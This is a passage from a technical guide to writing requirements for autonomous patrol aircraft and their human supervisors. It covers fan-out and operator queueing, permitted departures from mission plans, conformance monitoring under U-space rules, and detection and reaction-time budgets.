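With five aircraft, P(0) is 0.525, so the operator is busy 47.5 percent of the time and completes 0.2375 requests a minute. Each aircraft receives help once every 5/0.2375 = 21.05 minutes. It flies alone for 18 of those minutes and receives help for two, which leaves an average wait of about one minute. The table gives the same calculation for larger fleets.

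| Aircraft per operator | Operator busy | Average wait | Requests that wait more than a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 1.0 minute | 27% |
| 7 | 64% | 1.9 minutes | 43% |
| 10 | 83% | 4.0 minutes | 67% |

Doubling the fleet from five to ten aircraft roughly quadruples the wait. An aircraft flies 12 kilometres in four minutes, so its behaviour while waiting matters a great deal. Even with five aircraft, more than a quarter of requests would wait past the 60-second deadline in the sample requirement before the operator looked at them.

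The eight-minute limit doesn't specify how the operator's minutes are divided up, and this affects the wait. If the aircraft called every four and a half minutes and needed 30 seconds each time, its attention demand and fan-out would be unchanged, but the average wait with five aircraft would drop to about 16 seconds. However, the operator would have to switch between aircraft four times as often. A requirement should therefore limit the length of each interaction as well as the total.

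Robots in training can need little operator attention on average. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how long a person had to intervene while a single robot practised each of four tasks. On Test Tube, the most demanding task, the robot ran for 1,365 seconds and needed 42 seconds of help. The paper estimates that ten such robots would occupy one operator for 30.8 percent of the time, and ten on the least demanding task for 8.5 percent. It warns that these averages do not cap how many alerts could arrive at once or how long waits could be.

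### Why fan-out is an upper bound

An aircraft can also wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add both kinds of waiting time (WT) to the formula:

Fan-out = NT / (interaction time + WT) + 1.

If we count only the queueing delays in the table, the formula gives about four for a fleet of ten patrol aircraft and nearly seven for a fleet of five. The largest fleet for which the result is at least the fleet's size is six. This is well below the original estimate of ten, and it assumes an operator who notices every request immediately.

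Cummings and Mitchell tested how realistic that is. Twelve people each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences in two half-hour sessions, one with more unexpected changes than the other. Three people used each of four displays. The simplest was a table of times, and the most automated armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Interaction delays averaged 81.5 seconds, queueing delays 35 seconds, and delays from problems the operator had not noticed 263.7 seconds. Under the heavier workload, including these delays cut the predicted number of aircraft one operator could control by 36 percent with the most automated display and by up to 67 percent with the others.

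Another display highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended ways to spread out the work. People who used it became absorbed in improving the schedule and lost track of the aircraft. With only three people per display, the exact percentages are not reliable, but the unnoticed delays were large enough to be worth measuring in any new system. A calculation based only on neglect and interaction times omits them.

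Workload also limits how many aircraft one operator can handle. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. In the patrol example, seven aircraft would keep the operator just under that level, and eight would slightly exceed it.

Researchers disagree about whether fan-out is the maximum number of robots one person can manage. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* finds that the maximum is always at least equal to fan-out and depends on how much the times vary and the order in which the person serves the robots. They seem to disagree because they define managing a robot differently. In the queue above, the operator of ten aircraft is idle 17 percent of the time, so an eleventh aircraft would add some useful flying, although all of them would wait longer.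 Longer waits may be acceptable when robots are surveying a field and can safely stand still. A patrol aircraft keeps moving at 50 metres per second while it waits, so it is safer to treat fan-out as the maximum for this job.

### Experiments with teams of robots

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004), the first large test of the idea, replaced neglect time with activity time. Olsen and Wood had measured neglect time by placing simulated robots at random in a maze and seeing how long they made progress. The results were consistently too high. Users redirected robots heading for a dead end, and they set short goals because they did not trust the robots with longer ones. Olsen and Wood therefore measured activity time, which is how long a robot keeps making progress after a command until it stops or receives a new one. Fan-out is activity time divided by interaction time.

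In the main experiment, eight people competed for cash prizes by racing to find ten targets with up to 18 robots. Earlier volunteers, who received a flat payment, had not tried very hard. All the robots had the same controls but dealt with obstacles differently. Simple robots stopped, bouncing robots tried to work their way round, and planning robots looked for a path within their sensor range. The experimenters estimated fan-out from the average number of active robots.

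| Robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Interaction effort, 35% obstacles | Interaction effort, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 | 3.06 | 2.88 |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.77 | 3.38 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 9.09 | 2.88 | 2.69 |

Better robots and emptier mazes raised fan-out. Interaction effort showed no statistically significant difference between robots, as expected from the equation when the controls are the same. Effort rose by 25 to 46 percent on a smaller screen that forced people to scroll. When the bouncing robots went five times as fast, their fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62, an effect of speed that Olsen and Goodrich had described.

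This supports the equation less strongly than it might seem, because Olsen and Wood did not measure interaction time independently. They calculated it from activity time and fan-out, then checked whether it stayed constant. On the small screen it did not, as the simple robot required more effort than the other two. With eight people per race, the experiment could also easily miss a real difference.

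Crandall and colleagues ran a harder test by predicting one group's results from measurements of another. Thirteen people guided robots under two control schemes while other tasks interrupted them. The researchers used these measurements to predict completion times for teams of three robots using four combinations of the schemes. Another 24 people then ran those teams. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex ones, teams that relied mainly on the more demanding scheme finished much faster than predicted, because people parked robots in different areas and waited for a target to appear nearby. The predicted ranking of the teams was still almost exactly right. A buyer could reasonably use single-vehicle trials to choose between designs, but should test the full team before promising a staffing level.

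A later experiment shows why the full team is necessary. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) had twelve people retrieve objects from a maze with two, four, six or eight simulated robots. People did best with four to six. Larger teams retrieved more objects than pairs did, but left more robots behind when time ran out. None of the four prediction methods consistently predicted that range. The version with waiting times gave fairly consistent predictions that were too low, and the original formula's predictions rose with the size of the team used for the measurements.

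The reason was that neglect time changed with team size. People with two robots had time to keep correcting them, which shortened the neglect periods. People with eight left them alone for longer, partly because the robots had farther to go. A supplier's trial of one patrol aircraft with one attentive operator could therefore understate the aircraft's neglect time, while a laboratory test with no operator could overstate it.

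### What the operator believes the aircraft can do

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson, Goodrich and colleagues, 2025) builds this human element into the formula by dividing neglect time into the time a robot can operate by itself and the time a human estimates that it can. The robot's ability sets the potential fan-out, and the actual fan-out falls further below it as the gap between the human's estimate and the robot's ability grows. In the study, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out, and the new model was more accurate. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed the improvement in a second test setting.

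The patrol aircraft can fly alone for 18 minutes, but suppose its operator trusts it for only eight and checks it for two minutes each time. By the original formula, the operator can then handle five aircraft instead of ten, although the aircraft has not changed. If the operator instead trusts it for 30 minutes, it may be in difficulty for 12 minutes before the operator checks it.

Splitting neglect time this way answers part of the objection to Newman's trust-based definition, because a buyer can measure the robot's part and the human's part separately. If the aircraft can go 18 minutes without attention in trials but operators keep checking it after eight, the remedy is probably training or a clearer display, and a better route planner would help little.

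Commanding robots in groups can raise fan-out beyond these limits. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), on a system for military swarms, explains that a command sent to many robots spreads its interaction time across all of them. If a two-minute instruction served five patrol aircraft, each would account for 24 seconds. But this saving applies to instructions that suit the whole group, and a malfunctioning aircraft still needs individual attention. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found that group commands are necessary at large scale but make it harder for the operator to observe and direct individual robots.

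### Reading a ratio of people to vehicles

Cummings and Mitchell found earlier simulations in which one operator controlled one to 12 aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles, depending on the degree of automation. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites earlier work with eight to 12 robots. These figures are easy to misread because they describe what people managed in experiments, and a working service needs other staff as well.

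A ratio of pilots to aircraft in the air can leave out people the system depends on. In *Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025), a study of delivery drones in upstate New York, two certified pilots flew all 19 flights, but the season's data collection ended in mid-August when the aircraft went to Switzerland for maintenance. The ratio would not count the mechanics. According to the study, flights beyond the pilot's sight can also involve several operators who hand the aircraft over to each other, and the ratio might miss one who had just handed it over.

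The same study compared 16 flights within the pilot's sight with three flights beyond it that were more autonomous. The more autonomous flights deviated 71 percent less from their course, but they followed straight lines in lighter headwinds while the others flew large loops, so the route may explain much of the difference. Their distance per unit of flight time was 21 percent higher, yet their speed was 22 percent lower. These figures are hard to reconcile, because distance divided by time is a speed. Observers saw little difference in how well the pilots followed the flight path or understood the situation, but with two pilots and so few flights, the study had little chance of detecting one. The study did not measure neglect time, so it cannot be used to decide how many aircraft a pilot could supervise.

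For the patrol aircraft, "one operator for five aircraft" covers only the person at the control station during a patrol. If the service also needs two people to launch and recover the aircraft, a mechanic, and two analysts to study the images, then six people support five aircraft on each shift, which is more than one person per aircraft. A robotaxi company could count the staff who answer its cars' requests for help but leave out those who clean, charge and recover the cars. A swarm demonstration could omit the team that laid out and launched the drones. Buyers comparing ratios should ask for the total staff hours per vehicle hour and the number of vehicles that were moving at the time.

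Several operators can also share a fleet. NASA sponsors a working group on this, the Routine Autonomous Multi-Aircraft Operations Working Group, formerly the m:N Working Group, where m is the number of operators and N the number of aircraft. According to Military Aerospace's *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations* (2026), the group wants to find the smallest number of people who can safely oversee a growing fleet without having too much or too little to do. One subgroup is developing simulations of how often humans must intervene, so that fleet operators can assess safety before they apply for certification. Others work on measures of workload, the division of tasks and handovers between remote crew members.

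Operators can shorten waits by sharing aircraft, because one can take the next request while the other is stuck on a long one. In the queueing model, requests wait an average of 23 seconds when two operators share ten patrol aircraft, compared with 63 seconds when each handles five alone. This assumes that either operator can help any aircraft in two minutes. An operator who has never looked at a particular aircraft may need longer to understand its situation, which would reduce the gain.

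### When the operator has too little to do

An aircraft that almost never needs its operator does best on the measures so far, but people find it hard to stay alert when little happens. Cummings and Mitchell point out that situation awareness can decline when workload is low, through boredom and complacency, as well as when it is high. The delivery study cites earlier research in which operators on long surveillance missions became tired and disengaged. Its own flights lasted between two and 23 minutes, which gave the pilots little time to become bored.

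An inattentive operator may take longer to notice that something is wrong, and then needs time to work out what the aircraft has been doing and why it is in trouble. Crandall and colleagues call this second delay the switching interval, and observe that the robot's performance may keep falling during it. The same system therefore tends to have a longer interaction time in a quiet trial than in a busy one, when the operator has recently looked at every vehicle.

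Suppose a better version of the patrol aircraft can fly alone for 178 minutes and still needs two minutes of help. Its fan-out is 90. If the operator needs another six minutes to understand what is happening after nearly three hours without a call, interaction time rises to eight minutes and fan-out falls to about 23. That is still more than enough for a fleet of five, and the operator's average workload is very low. But the aircraft flies 18 kilometres during those six minutes with a problem that nobody yet understands.

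Average attention demand does not reveal this risk, because six minutes in three hours hardly changes the average. The requirement needs a separate limit on how long the operator takes to respond correctly after a long quiet period. To check it, testers should introduce a problem without warning late in an uneventful eight-hour patrol and start timing when the aircraft first needs help, even if the operator hasn't noticed.

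## Stating the plan and how far the system may depart from it

An operator with five aircraft has to leave each one to carry out its plan unsupervised for most of the patrol. To judge whether an aircraft carried out its plan properly, a test engineer has to know what the plan required and how far the aircraft could depart from it without the operator's approval. Both depend on how much the plan leaves the aircraft to decide.

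### Four ways to state a plan

A plan stated as a list of waypoints leaves the fewest decisions to the system. The National Research Council calls systems that follow a preplanned script "scripted", and gives smart bombs as an example. For the patrol aircraft, the list would contain positions, heights and times. Keeping to the plan means flying close to the lines between the points and reaching each point on time. The engineer checks this by comparing the recorded track with the planned one.

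A task with constraints specifies the job and its limits, such as searching a rectangle by noon while staying below 500 metres and out of the firing range. The aircraft may use any search pattern. It keeps to the plan if it finishes the job without breaking a constraint, so the engineer checks the area covered, the finishing time and the aircraft's position relative to each boundary. ASDNews' *GA-ASI Makes Another Autonomous Aerial Intercept* (2026) describes a test of this kind with the MQ-20 Avenger, a jet-powered drone. The operator assigned zones for the aircraft to stay inside and others to avoid, and it complied throughout the flight. According to GA-ASI, the manufacturer, the test also included a live engagement with a crewed aircraft. This is the company's own account, but a buyer could check the aircraft's compliance with the zones from a position log.

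A goal with priorities leaves the choice of tasks open as well. The operator might want the aircraft to find as many fishing boats as possible, starting with those near a marine reserve. No single track is correct, so keeping to the plan means choosing the option that best serves the priorities, given the information the aircraft has at the time. To check this, the engineer needs a log of that information, the options and their scores to rerun the decision. A poor result doesn't prove that the aircraft departed from its plan. If it searched the north first because fog was forecast in the south, it kept to the plan even if the fog appeared in the north.

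A commander's intent, the military term for a short statement of what an operation should achieve and why, leaves the most undecided. It lets subordinates carry on when the detailed plan no longer fits. For the patrol, it might be "We need to know by dawn whether smugglers are landing on this coast." The system keeps to the plan if it serves that purpose, and people have to judge this themselves, usually afterwards. A contract can quote the intent but must also translate it into goals, priorities and limits that an engineer can check.

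### How a system can make a new plan and still keep to its plan

An autonomous system is supposed to keep to its plan, but under many definitions a system is autonomous only if it can choose its own course of action. *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles* (MahmoudZadeh, Powers and Bairam Zadeh, 2020) includes replanning the mission in that ability, so by that definition a vehicle that can only follow its plan exactly would not be autonomous.

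Dividing the plan into goals, limits and a route resolves the contradiction. People set the goals and limits, which the system must keep to. The system chooses the route and may change it as needed. If fog covers half of the patrol aircraft's area and the aircraft searches the clear half first, it has changed its route but kept to its goals and limits.

In an early experiment described by the National Research Council, software aboard NASA's Deep Space One probe planned the spacecraft's activities for several days. It used models of the hardware to detect failures, then replanned to keep the spacecraft in the state its controllers wanted. Such replanning was unusual at the time. In 2005 the council's committee found that the Navy's planning tools could produce detailed plans before a flight but could not adapt them quickly to events. It also found that most unmanned vehicles relied heavily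 on people to make such changes.

The limits matter more when the system cannot contact its operator. MahmoudZadeh and colleagues explain that autonomous underwater vehicles can often exchange data with an operator only before and after a mission. Such a vehicle cannot request a wider limit during the mission, so its planners have to decide on every permitted departure beforehand. The patrol aircraft usually has a link to its operator, so its limits can be tighter.

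### When following the order defeats its purpose

This division works only if the goals and limits express what people want. Suppose the order is to fly over every square kilometre of the search area by noon, and fog covers the whole area. The aircraft could complete the pattern and pass every check without seeing a single boat, and the patrol would have achieved nothing.

Whoever writes the plan can prevent this by defining the goal by its result, such as covering each square kilometre in visibility good enough to detect a five-metre boat. The plan should also list the conditions it depends on, so that the aircraft can replan or ask when one fails. The National Research Council describes a similar function of planning systems, called plan diagnosis, which uses updated information to assess whether the system needs a new plan.

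Limits can also stop the aircraft from achieving the plan's purpose. Suppose the aircraft is looking for a missing boat and detects it drifting a kilometre outside the search area. A human crew would probably go and look. But if the aircraft could cross any limit whenever it judged that the purpose required it, the limits would not protect against its bad judgement, and people set limits largely for that protection.

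The plan is safer if it specifies in advance which limits the aircraft may exceed. For example, it could allow the aircraft to follow a vessel in distress up to five kilometres outside the search area, but never into the firing range. In any other case, the aircraft has to ask the operator. A boat drifting at one metre per second moves only 60 metres during a 60-second wait, so the delay does little harm here. A delay can be far more harmful in combat.

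A new threat can also make a plan unworkable. In an example from *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026), eight drones are on their way to strike an airfield when a surface-to-air missile system appears near the runway. Software can work out alternative plans, but one may complete more of the tasks while another loses fewer drones. If nobody has ranked those outcomes, the software has no basis for choosing, and a person has to decide.

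### Writing the permitted departures

A permitted departure is how far the system may deviate from its plan without approval. It can apply to space, time, resources or the task itself. The values below are illustrative.

| What may change | Limit for the patrol aircraft | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Up to 2 km to either side of the planned track, but never into the firing range | Recorded position |
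| Time | Up to five minutes more than planned on any leg | Time at the start and end of each leg |
| Resources | Any fuel use that leaves enough to return with 45 minutes in reserve | Fuel estimate throughout the flight |
| Task | Legs in any order, but none left out | List of completed legs |

Each limit needs a defined reference point. If the aircraft measured the two kilometres from its new track after each replan, it could move another two kilometres each time, with no limit on the total. The limit should therefore be measured from the last plan a person approved.

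Small departures can also add up. A 1,440-kilometre patrol has 48 legs of 30 kilometres, so an aircraft that took five extra minutes on each leg would take four hours longer overall. The requirement therefore needs a limit for the whole patrol as well as for each leg.

Suppose a storm blocks one 30-kilometre leg. The aircraft can avoid it by flying through a point 6 kilometres to the side of the leg's midpoint. Ignoring wind and the width of the turns, the detour is two straight lines of √(15² + 6²) ≈ 16.16 kilometres each, or about 32.3 kilometres in total. The extra 2.3 kilometres take 46 seconds at 50 metres per second, well within the five-minute limit. But the detour takes the aircraft 6 kilometres off its track, which breaks the 2-kilometre limit, so it must ask.

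The time limit alone would hardly have constrained the aircraft. It flies 15 kilometres in five minutes, which is enough for a detour through a point almost 17 kilometres to the side.

The aircraft should ask the operator as soon as it knows that the detour will break the 2-kilometre limit. If it leaves its track at the start of the leg, it reaches that limit after about 108 seconds. A request sent at the turn would leave time for an answer within 60 seconds, but a busy operator may take longer.

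### A rule that a computer can check

Engineers can state such limits in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "within 30 seconds" to ordinary logic. Software can then check a flight record against the rule, or check the flight while it is under way. The sideways limit could be written as:

G (d > 2 → (p ∨ F[0,30] (d ≤ 2)))

Here, d is the distance from the approved track in kilometres, and p is true while the operator's permission is in force. G means "at every moment of the patrol", the arrow means "if … then", ∨ means "or", and F[0,30] means "at some moment in the next 30 seconds". In words, whenever the aircraft is more than two kilometres off its track, it must either have permission or get back within that limit in 30 seconds, a period that allows for gusts.

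Without permission, the storm detour would break this rule, because the aircraft would be more than two kilometres from its track for about seven minutes. Software checking the rule during the flight could confirm the breach only after the 30-second allowance had passed. A shorter allowance would let it confirm breaches sooner but would cause more false alarms.

Writing the rule out exactly also makes loopholes easier to find. An aircraft could stray to 2.3 kilometres, return to 1.9 kilometres within 30 seconds, and repeat this all day without breaking the rule. A second rule could close this loophole by limiting the total time spent beyond two kilometres. The engineer can't use temporal logic to decide whether two kilometres is a sensible limit.

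### How drone traffic services detect a breach

European law already limits how far a drone may depart from its plan in U-space, which is airspace where drones may fly only with the support of digital traffic services. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) requires a drone operator to request authorisation for each flight. The service provider checks the request and, if it accepts, specifies how far the flight may deviate. An operator who cannot stay within that limit must request a new authorisation.

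According to guidance in *Easy Access Rules for U-space* (2024), from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), a flight authorisation request describes the flight as one or more four-dimensional volumes, which are blocks of airspace with a floor, a ceiling, sides, and times of entry and exit. The U-space service provider adds the deviation thresholds to these volumes and rejects the request if the result overlaps with a flight it has already authorised.

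During the flight, a conformance monitoring service compares the drone's reported position with its authorised volume and can warn the operator as the drone approaches the boundary. The provider should confirm a breach when the drone has been outside the volume and its thresholds for more than 5 percent of the time. A drone still in the air after its authorisation expires is also in breach, wherever it is. In 99 percent of cases, the provider should alert the operator within five seconds of detecting a breach. The regulation also requires the provider to alert nearby drone operators, other service providers and the relevant air traffic units. Conformance monitoring is compulsory only where a member state requires it.

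The patrol aircraft would fly 250 metres in those five seconds, which is a tolerable delay. The percentage is a bigger problem, because EASA doesn't specify the period over which the provider should measure it. Over an eight-hour patrol, 5 percent is 24 minutes, or 72 kilometres of flying. The storm detour takes the aircraft beyond the 2-kilometre limit for seven minutes, which is only 1.5 percent, so it would pass a 5 percent test over the whole patrol. A percentage is reasonable for gusts and navigation errors, but deliberate detours need an absolute limit.

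NASA researchers found a related weakness in an ASTM International standard that requires a drone to be inside its declared volume for at least 95 percent of its flight time. In *A Method of Compliance for Achieving Target Collision Risk in UTM Operations*, Xue, Kuo and colleagues (2024) concluded that this figure is not enough to calculate the risk of collision, because it doesn't specify how the drone's positions are distributed. A drone just outside its volume counts the same as one several kilometres away. They proposed adding a requirement for the distribution, and assumed a normal distribution in their own model.

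The 95 percent rule alone would allow the patrol aircraft to spend up to 24 minutes of an eight-hour patrol more than four kilometres off its track. If its sideways errors also followed a normal distribution, with 5 percent of them beyond two kilometres, it would spend only about 2.5 seconds that far off.

ASTM (2022) covers both awareness of individual flights that leave their volumes and the aggregate conformance of many flights. Monitoring aggregate conformance has proved harder to put into practice. The US Federal Aviation Administration tested parts of the standard in the field, and its *UFT Final Report* lists aggregate monitoring among the gaps that still needed work. The report also found that giving operators more information about the airspace helped them replan their flights.

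In shared airspace, wide limits restrict other flights. A corridor extending 2 kilometres to each side of a 30-kilometre leg covers 120 square kilometres, and one wide enough for the storm detour covers 360. In U-space, other flights of the same priority could not use that space at the same time. A drone authorised for only the narrow corridor could request more space during the flight, but the traffic service provider would reject any change that conflicted with another authorised flight of equal or higher priority. The drone would therefore need both its operator's permission for the detour and a new authorisation from the provider, which might refuse even if the operator approved.

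### Giving the plan to the aircraft

Detailed goals and limits are of little use if they take the operator too long to enter, but they can be prepared in advance as "plays". Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman (2007) called such designs "delegation interfaces". The operator assigns a task much as a sports captain calls a play the team already knows. The patrol operator might choose "inspect vessel" and mark a boat on the map. The play would already contain the approach, the minimum distance, the permitted delay and the return to the search, and the operator could change any of these.

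If plays cut the operator's interaction time from two minutes to 30 seconds and neglect time stayed at 18 minutes, fan-out would rise from 10 to 37. Engineers can also test each play and its limits before the patrol. But plays exist only for situations that somebody foresaw, so the operator still needs another way to give instructions. In an MQ-20 flight, GA-ASI let a pilot activate skills, such as pairing weapons with targets, "like play calls" and monitor them on a tablet.

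Ernst and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center designed a display for fighter pilots who manage several drones. The pilots set objectives and priorities, and software proposes plans. The display shows the current plan's expected success at the top, and below it how well the plan meets the objectives and how risky it is. Further down, icons for matters such as timing and the danger to each group of aircraft turn yellow or red when something is wrong. If the plan runs into problems, the software shows it beside two alternatives, and the pilot can compare them on a map and a timeline.

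In one example, a plan has 60 percent compliance, 80 percent risk and an overall success rate of 40 percent. That rate equals the average of the compliance (60) and 100 minus the risk (20). If the software calculates it this way, a plan that met every objective at 100 percent risk would score 50 percent, higher than the plan in the example. Pilots therefore need to see the compliance and risk figures separately. Several fighter pilots helped to develop the display, but the team had not yet evaluated it with them. Airline and drone pilots had done well with earlier displays based on the same approach.

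The same layout would suit the storm request. The patrol operator could compare a detour that adds 46 seconds but goes 6 kilometres off the track with a wait that stays within 2 kilometres of it but might last longer than 5 minutes. The layout would show which limit each option breaks.

The US Navy has tried to pass a plan directly from human planners to an aircraft. It had already flown an autonomous target drone beyond its remote operator's visual range, which the Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR, 2026) presented as groundwork for autonomous mission planning. On 10 September 2026, it used an MQ-20 to demonstrate Collaborative Autonomy Mission Planning (CAMP). Ryan (2026) explains in *Navy Tests Mission Planning for Autonomous Aircraft* that planners set each aircraft's role, timing, authorities and limitations in the Navy's existing planning system, and CAMP then translated these into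 a format the aircraft could use. The Navy wants CAMP to work with different aircraft so planners don't have to prepare a separate version for each. According to Naval Today's *US Navy taps GA-ASI for next-gen CAMP project* (2026), the project was also meant to cover rules of engagement and thresholds for AI decisions.

The programme manager said this link could reduce the burden on operators. The claim is plausible, and the Navy could test it by measuring interaction time with and without CAMP.

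Accounts of the demonstration differ on how much the plan left open. Ceder (2026), in *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning*, describes a plan that specified what the aircraft should do and when, which the aircraft then carried out. The manufacturer's press release, published as Seapower's *GA-ASI, U.S. Navy to Demonstrate Collaborative Autonomous Mission Planning for Simulated Battle* (2026), credits the software with understanding the commander's intent and adapting the plan in real time, in an exercise that combined real and simulated aircraft. But the release describes the software as receiving objectives, constraints and information about threats, which amount to a goal with limits. Adapting a plan to these is useful and can be checked. Showing that the software understood the intent would take a harder test, in which following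 the written objectives would defeat the commander's purpose and the aircraft had to detect the conflict.

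## Stating what the system must notice and how fast it must react

The patrol aircraft can't request a detour around a storm it hasn't detected, and its operator, who is also supervising four other aircraft, may not have noticed the storm either. A requirement therefore has to specify what the aircraft must detect, at what distance and how reliably, and how soon it must react.

### From human awareness to machine functions

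Human factors researchers call this ability situational awareness. The usual definition comes from a 1988 paper by Mica Endsley and has three levels. People perceive what is around them, understand what it means for their task, and predict what will happen next. A pilot reaches the first level by noticing a speck in the windscreen, the second by recognising it as a glider, which has no engine to climb out of the way, and the third by expecting it to pass in front of the aircraft in 20 seconds. Endsley was describing people, but each level has a counterpart in a machine.

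Perception here means detection and tracking. Detection software marks objects in each camera frame or radar sweep. Tracking software links the marks from successive frames or sweeps into one object with a position, speed and heading.

Understanding means classifying an object and judging what it means for the mission. In *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) use two roads to show why classification alone is not enough. On both, the car's sensors find clear road ahead. On a motorway with a queue in the right-hand lane, the car can drive on. Outside a school just after lessons end, with a school bus waiting, children may step out between parked cars, and even the speed limit may be too fast. The risk also depends on whether it is a school holiday. Ullrich and colleagues judged that human drivers were still better at combining such clues. Context matters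 at sea too, where a stationary boat is normal on a fishing ground but may be in trouble in a shipping lane.

Prediction becomes a forecast of where each object will go. The simplest forecast assumes that both craft keep their course and speed. If **r** is the other craft's position relative to the aircraft and **v** its relative velocity, they are closest after

t = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²,

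when the distance between them is |**r** + **v**t|. The result is only as good as the track. An intruder at 70 metres per second flies 1,750 metres in 25 seconds, so an error of two degrees in its estimated heading shifts its forecast position by about 60 metres.

The other craft may also react. According to Ullrich and colleagues, cars drive more aggressively when their forecasts include other road users' responses to the cars' own plans. The patrol aircraft shouldn't count on another pilot to make way, because that pilot may not have seen it.

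### The system's own condition

The aircraft also has to monitor itself. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), written while Endsley was the service's chief scientist, recommends that autonomous systems check how old and reliable their data are, whether their communications work, and whether the assumptions behind their design still hold.

Sensors need health checks because a failed sensor can wrongly indicate that there is no hazard. A camera with ice on its lens reports no traffic, just as it would in an empty sky. The aircraft could check that the camera still detects the horizon.

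The aircraft must also estimate how wrong its position might be. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) cites NASA's DART, an autonomous spacecraft that failed to maintain accurate navigation data in 2005 and collided with the satellite it was approaching. Suppose the patrol aircraft loses satellite positioning and its error grows by one metre every second. After five minutes, it could be 300 metres from its calculated position, so it should treat its 2-kilometre limit as 1.7 kilometres. It also can't rely on another aircraft's broadcast position to pass that aircraft at a distance of 150 metres. A camera avoids this problem because it measures the other aircraft's direction from the patrol aircraft.

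The aircraft has to detect when it leaves its operating conditions. If its approval requires five kilometres of visibility, the aircraft needs a way to measure visibility.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

A pilot who can't make out an object usually realises this and looks again, but software may label the object wrongly with high confidence. *AI Awareness* (2025) rates autonomous vehicles high on situational awareness but as having no self-awareness and no metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). These ratings are judgements, not measurements. Health checks provide a little of this self-monitoring, but engineers can write them only for failures they have thought of. The U.S. Air Force report calls most automation up to 2015 brittle, meaning it worked well in the situations its designers had foreseen and needed a person in the others.

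The operator is a poor backup for a missed detection. The same report notes that people's vigilance can decline after as little as 30 minutes of monitoring, whereas a working camera system checks every frame. Operators ashore also have a limited view. At a workshop reported in National Academies' *Human-Systems Integration Issues for UASs and Automation Technologies* (2018), Endsley explained that remote pilots have a narrow field of view, often from sensors that don't point in the direction of flight.

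The three levels don't correspond to three separate pieces of software. Ullrich and colleagues point out that forecasts depend on classification and can also improve it, which limits what engineers can learn by checking each module alone. For example, software that labels a distant aircraft as a bird may forecast an erratic path, then treat noisy position data as confirmation that it is a bird. The requirement should therefore set values for each step and a result for the whole chain, such as the distance at which the unmanned aircraft passes an intruder.

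### Writing the detection requirement

"The aircraft shall detect other aircraft" leaves out almost everything a test engineer needs. For the patrol aircraft, a more useful version might read as follows, with illustrative numbers:

*Over open water, by day, in visibility of at least five kilometres, the aircraft detects any aircraft with a wingspan of ten metres or more that approaches from ahead at up to 70 metres per second, whether or not it broadcasts its position. It confirms at least 99 percent of these aircraft before they come within two kilometres. It makes no more than one unnecessary avoiding turn in ten patrols. It passes every aircraft it avoids at a distance of at least 150 metres.*

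A requirement has to state both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, because a supplier can improve either one by making the other worse. Suppose an unmanned aircraft's camera system checks the sky once a second. It detects a real aircraft within three kilometres on 90 percent of checks, and reports one that isn't there on 1 percent. An eight-hour patrol has 28,800 checks, so an unmanned aircraft that turned at every report would make about 288 unnecessary turns, or one every 100 seconds on average.

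Requiring three detections in four checks changes this dramatically:

- Probability of confirming a real aircraft: 4 × 0.9³ × 0.1 + 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.948
- Probability of confirming a false one: 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

With 7,200 groups of four checks per patrol, the aircraft would make an unnecessary turn about once in 35 patrols. Each group takes four seconds and has a miss rate of 5.2 percent. A second group would reduce the miss rate to 0.3 percent but add another four seconds of delay.

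This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, but real errors often aren't. The system may mistake a gull for an aircraft on four checks in a row, or miss a white aircraft against a white cloud on all four. The supplier should therefore measure both rates in flight, with birds and clouds present.

The direction of approach also matters. An intruder overtaking from behind at 70 metres per second closes at only 20, which leaves plenty of time to react, but a forward-facing camera will not detect it.

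### A reaction budget

A reaction budget is the time between detecting a hazard and the last moment when acting still helps. All the steps of the response must share this time. Suppose an intruder flies head-on towards the patrol aircraft at 70 metres per second, and the camera first detects it at three kilometres. The patrol aircraft flies at 50 metres per second, so the gap closes at 120 metres per second and the two meet in 3,000/120 = 25 seconds.

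The longest step is the turn. An aircraft at speed V and bank angle φ turns in a circle of radius

R = V² / (g tan φ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. At 50 metres per second and 30 degrees of bank, R is 441 metres. After turning through an angle θ, the aircraft has moved sideways by R(1 − cos θ). To gain 150 metres it has to turn through 49 degrees, which takes 7.5 seconds.

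| Step | Aircraft decides | Operator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the track | 4 s | 4 s |
| Choose a turn | 1 s | 1 s |
| Link delay | 0 s | 2 s |
| Operator's decision | 0 s | 15 s |
| Turn to gain 150 m | 7.5 s | 7.5 s |
| Total | 12.5 s | 29.5 s |
| Left over from 25 s | 12.5 s | −4.5 s |
| Shortest workable detection range | 1.5 km | 3.54 km |

If the aircraft decides, half the time is left, which is enough for a second attempt at confirming the track and the second or two the aircraft needs to roll into its bank. If it waits for the operator, it will have been turning for only three seconds when the intruder arrives, and will have moved about 25 metres to the side. The aircraft therefore has to make this decision on board.

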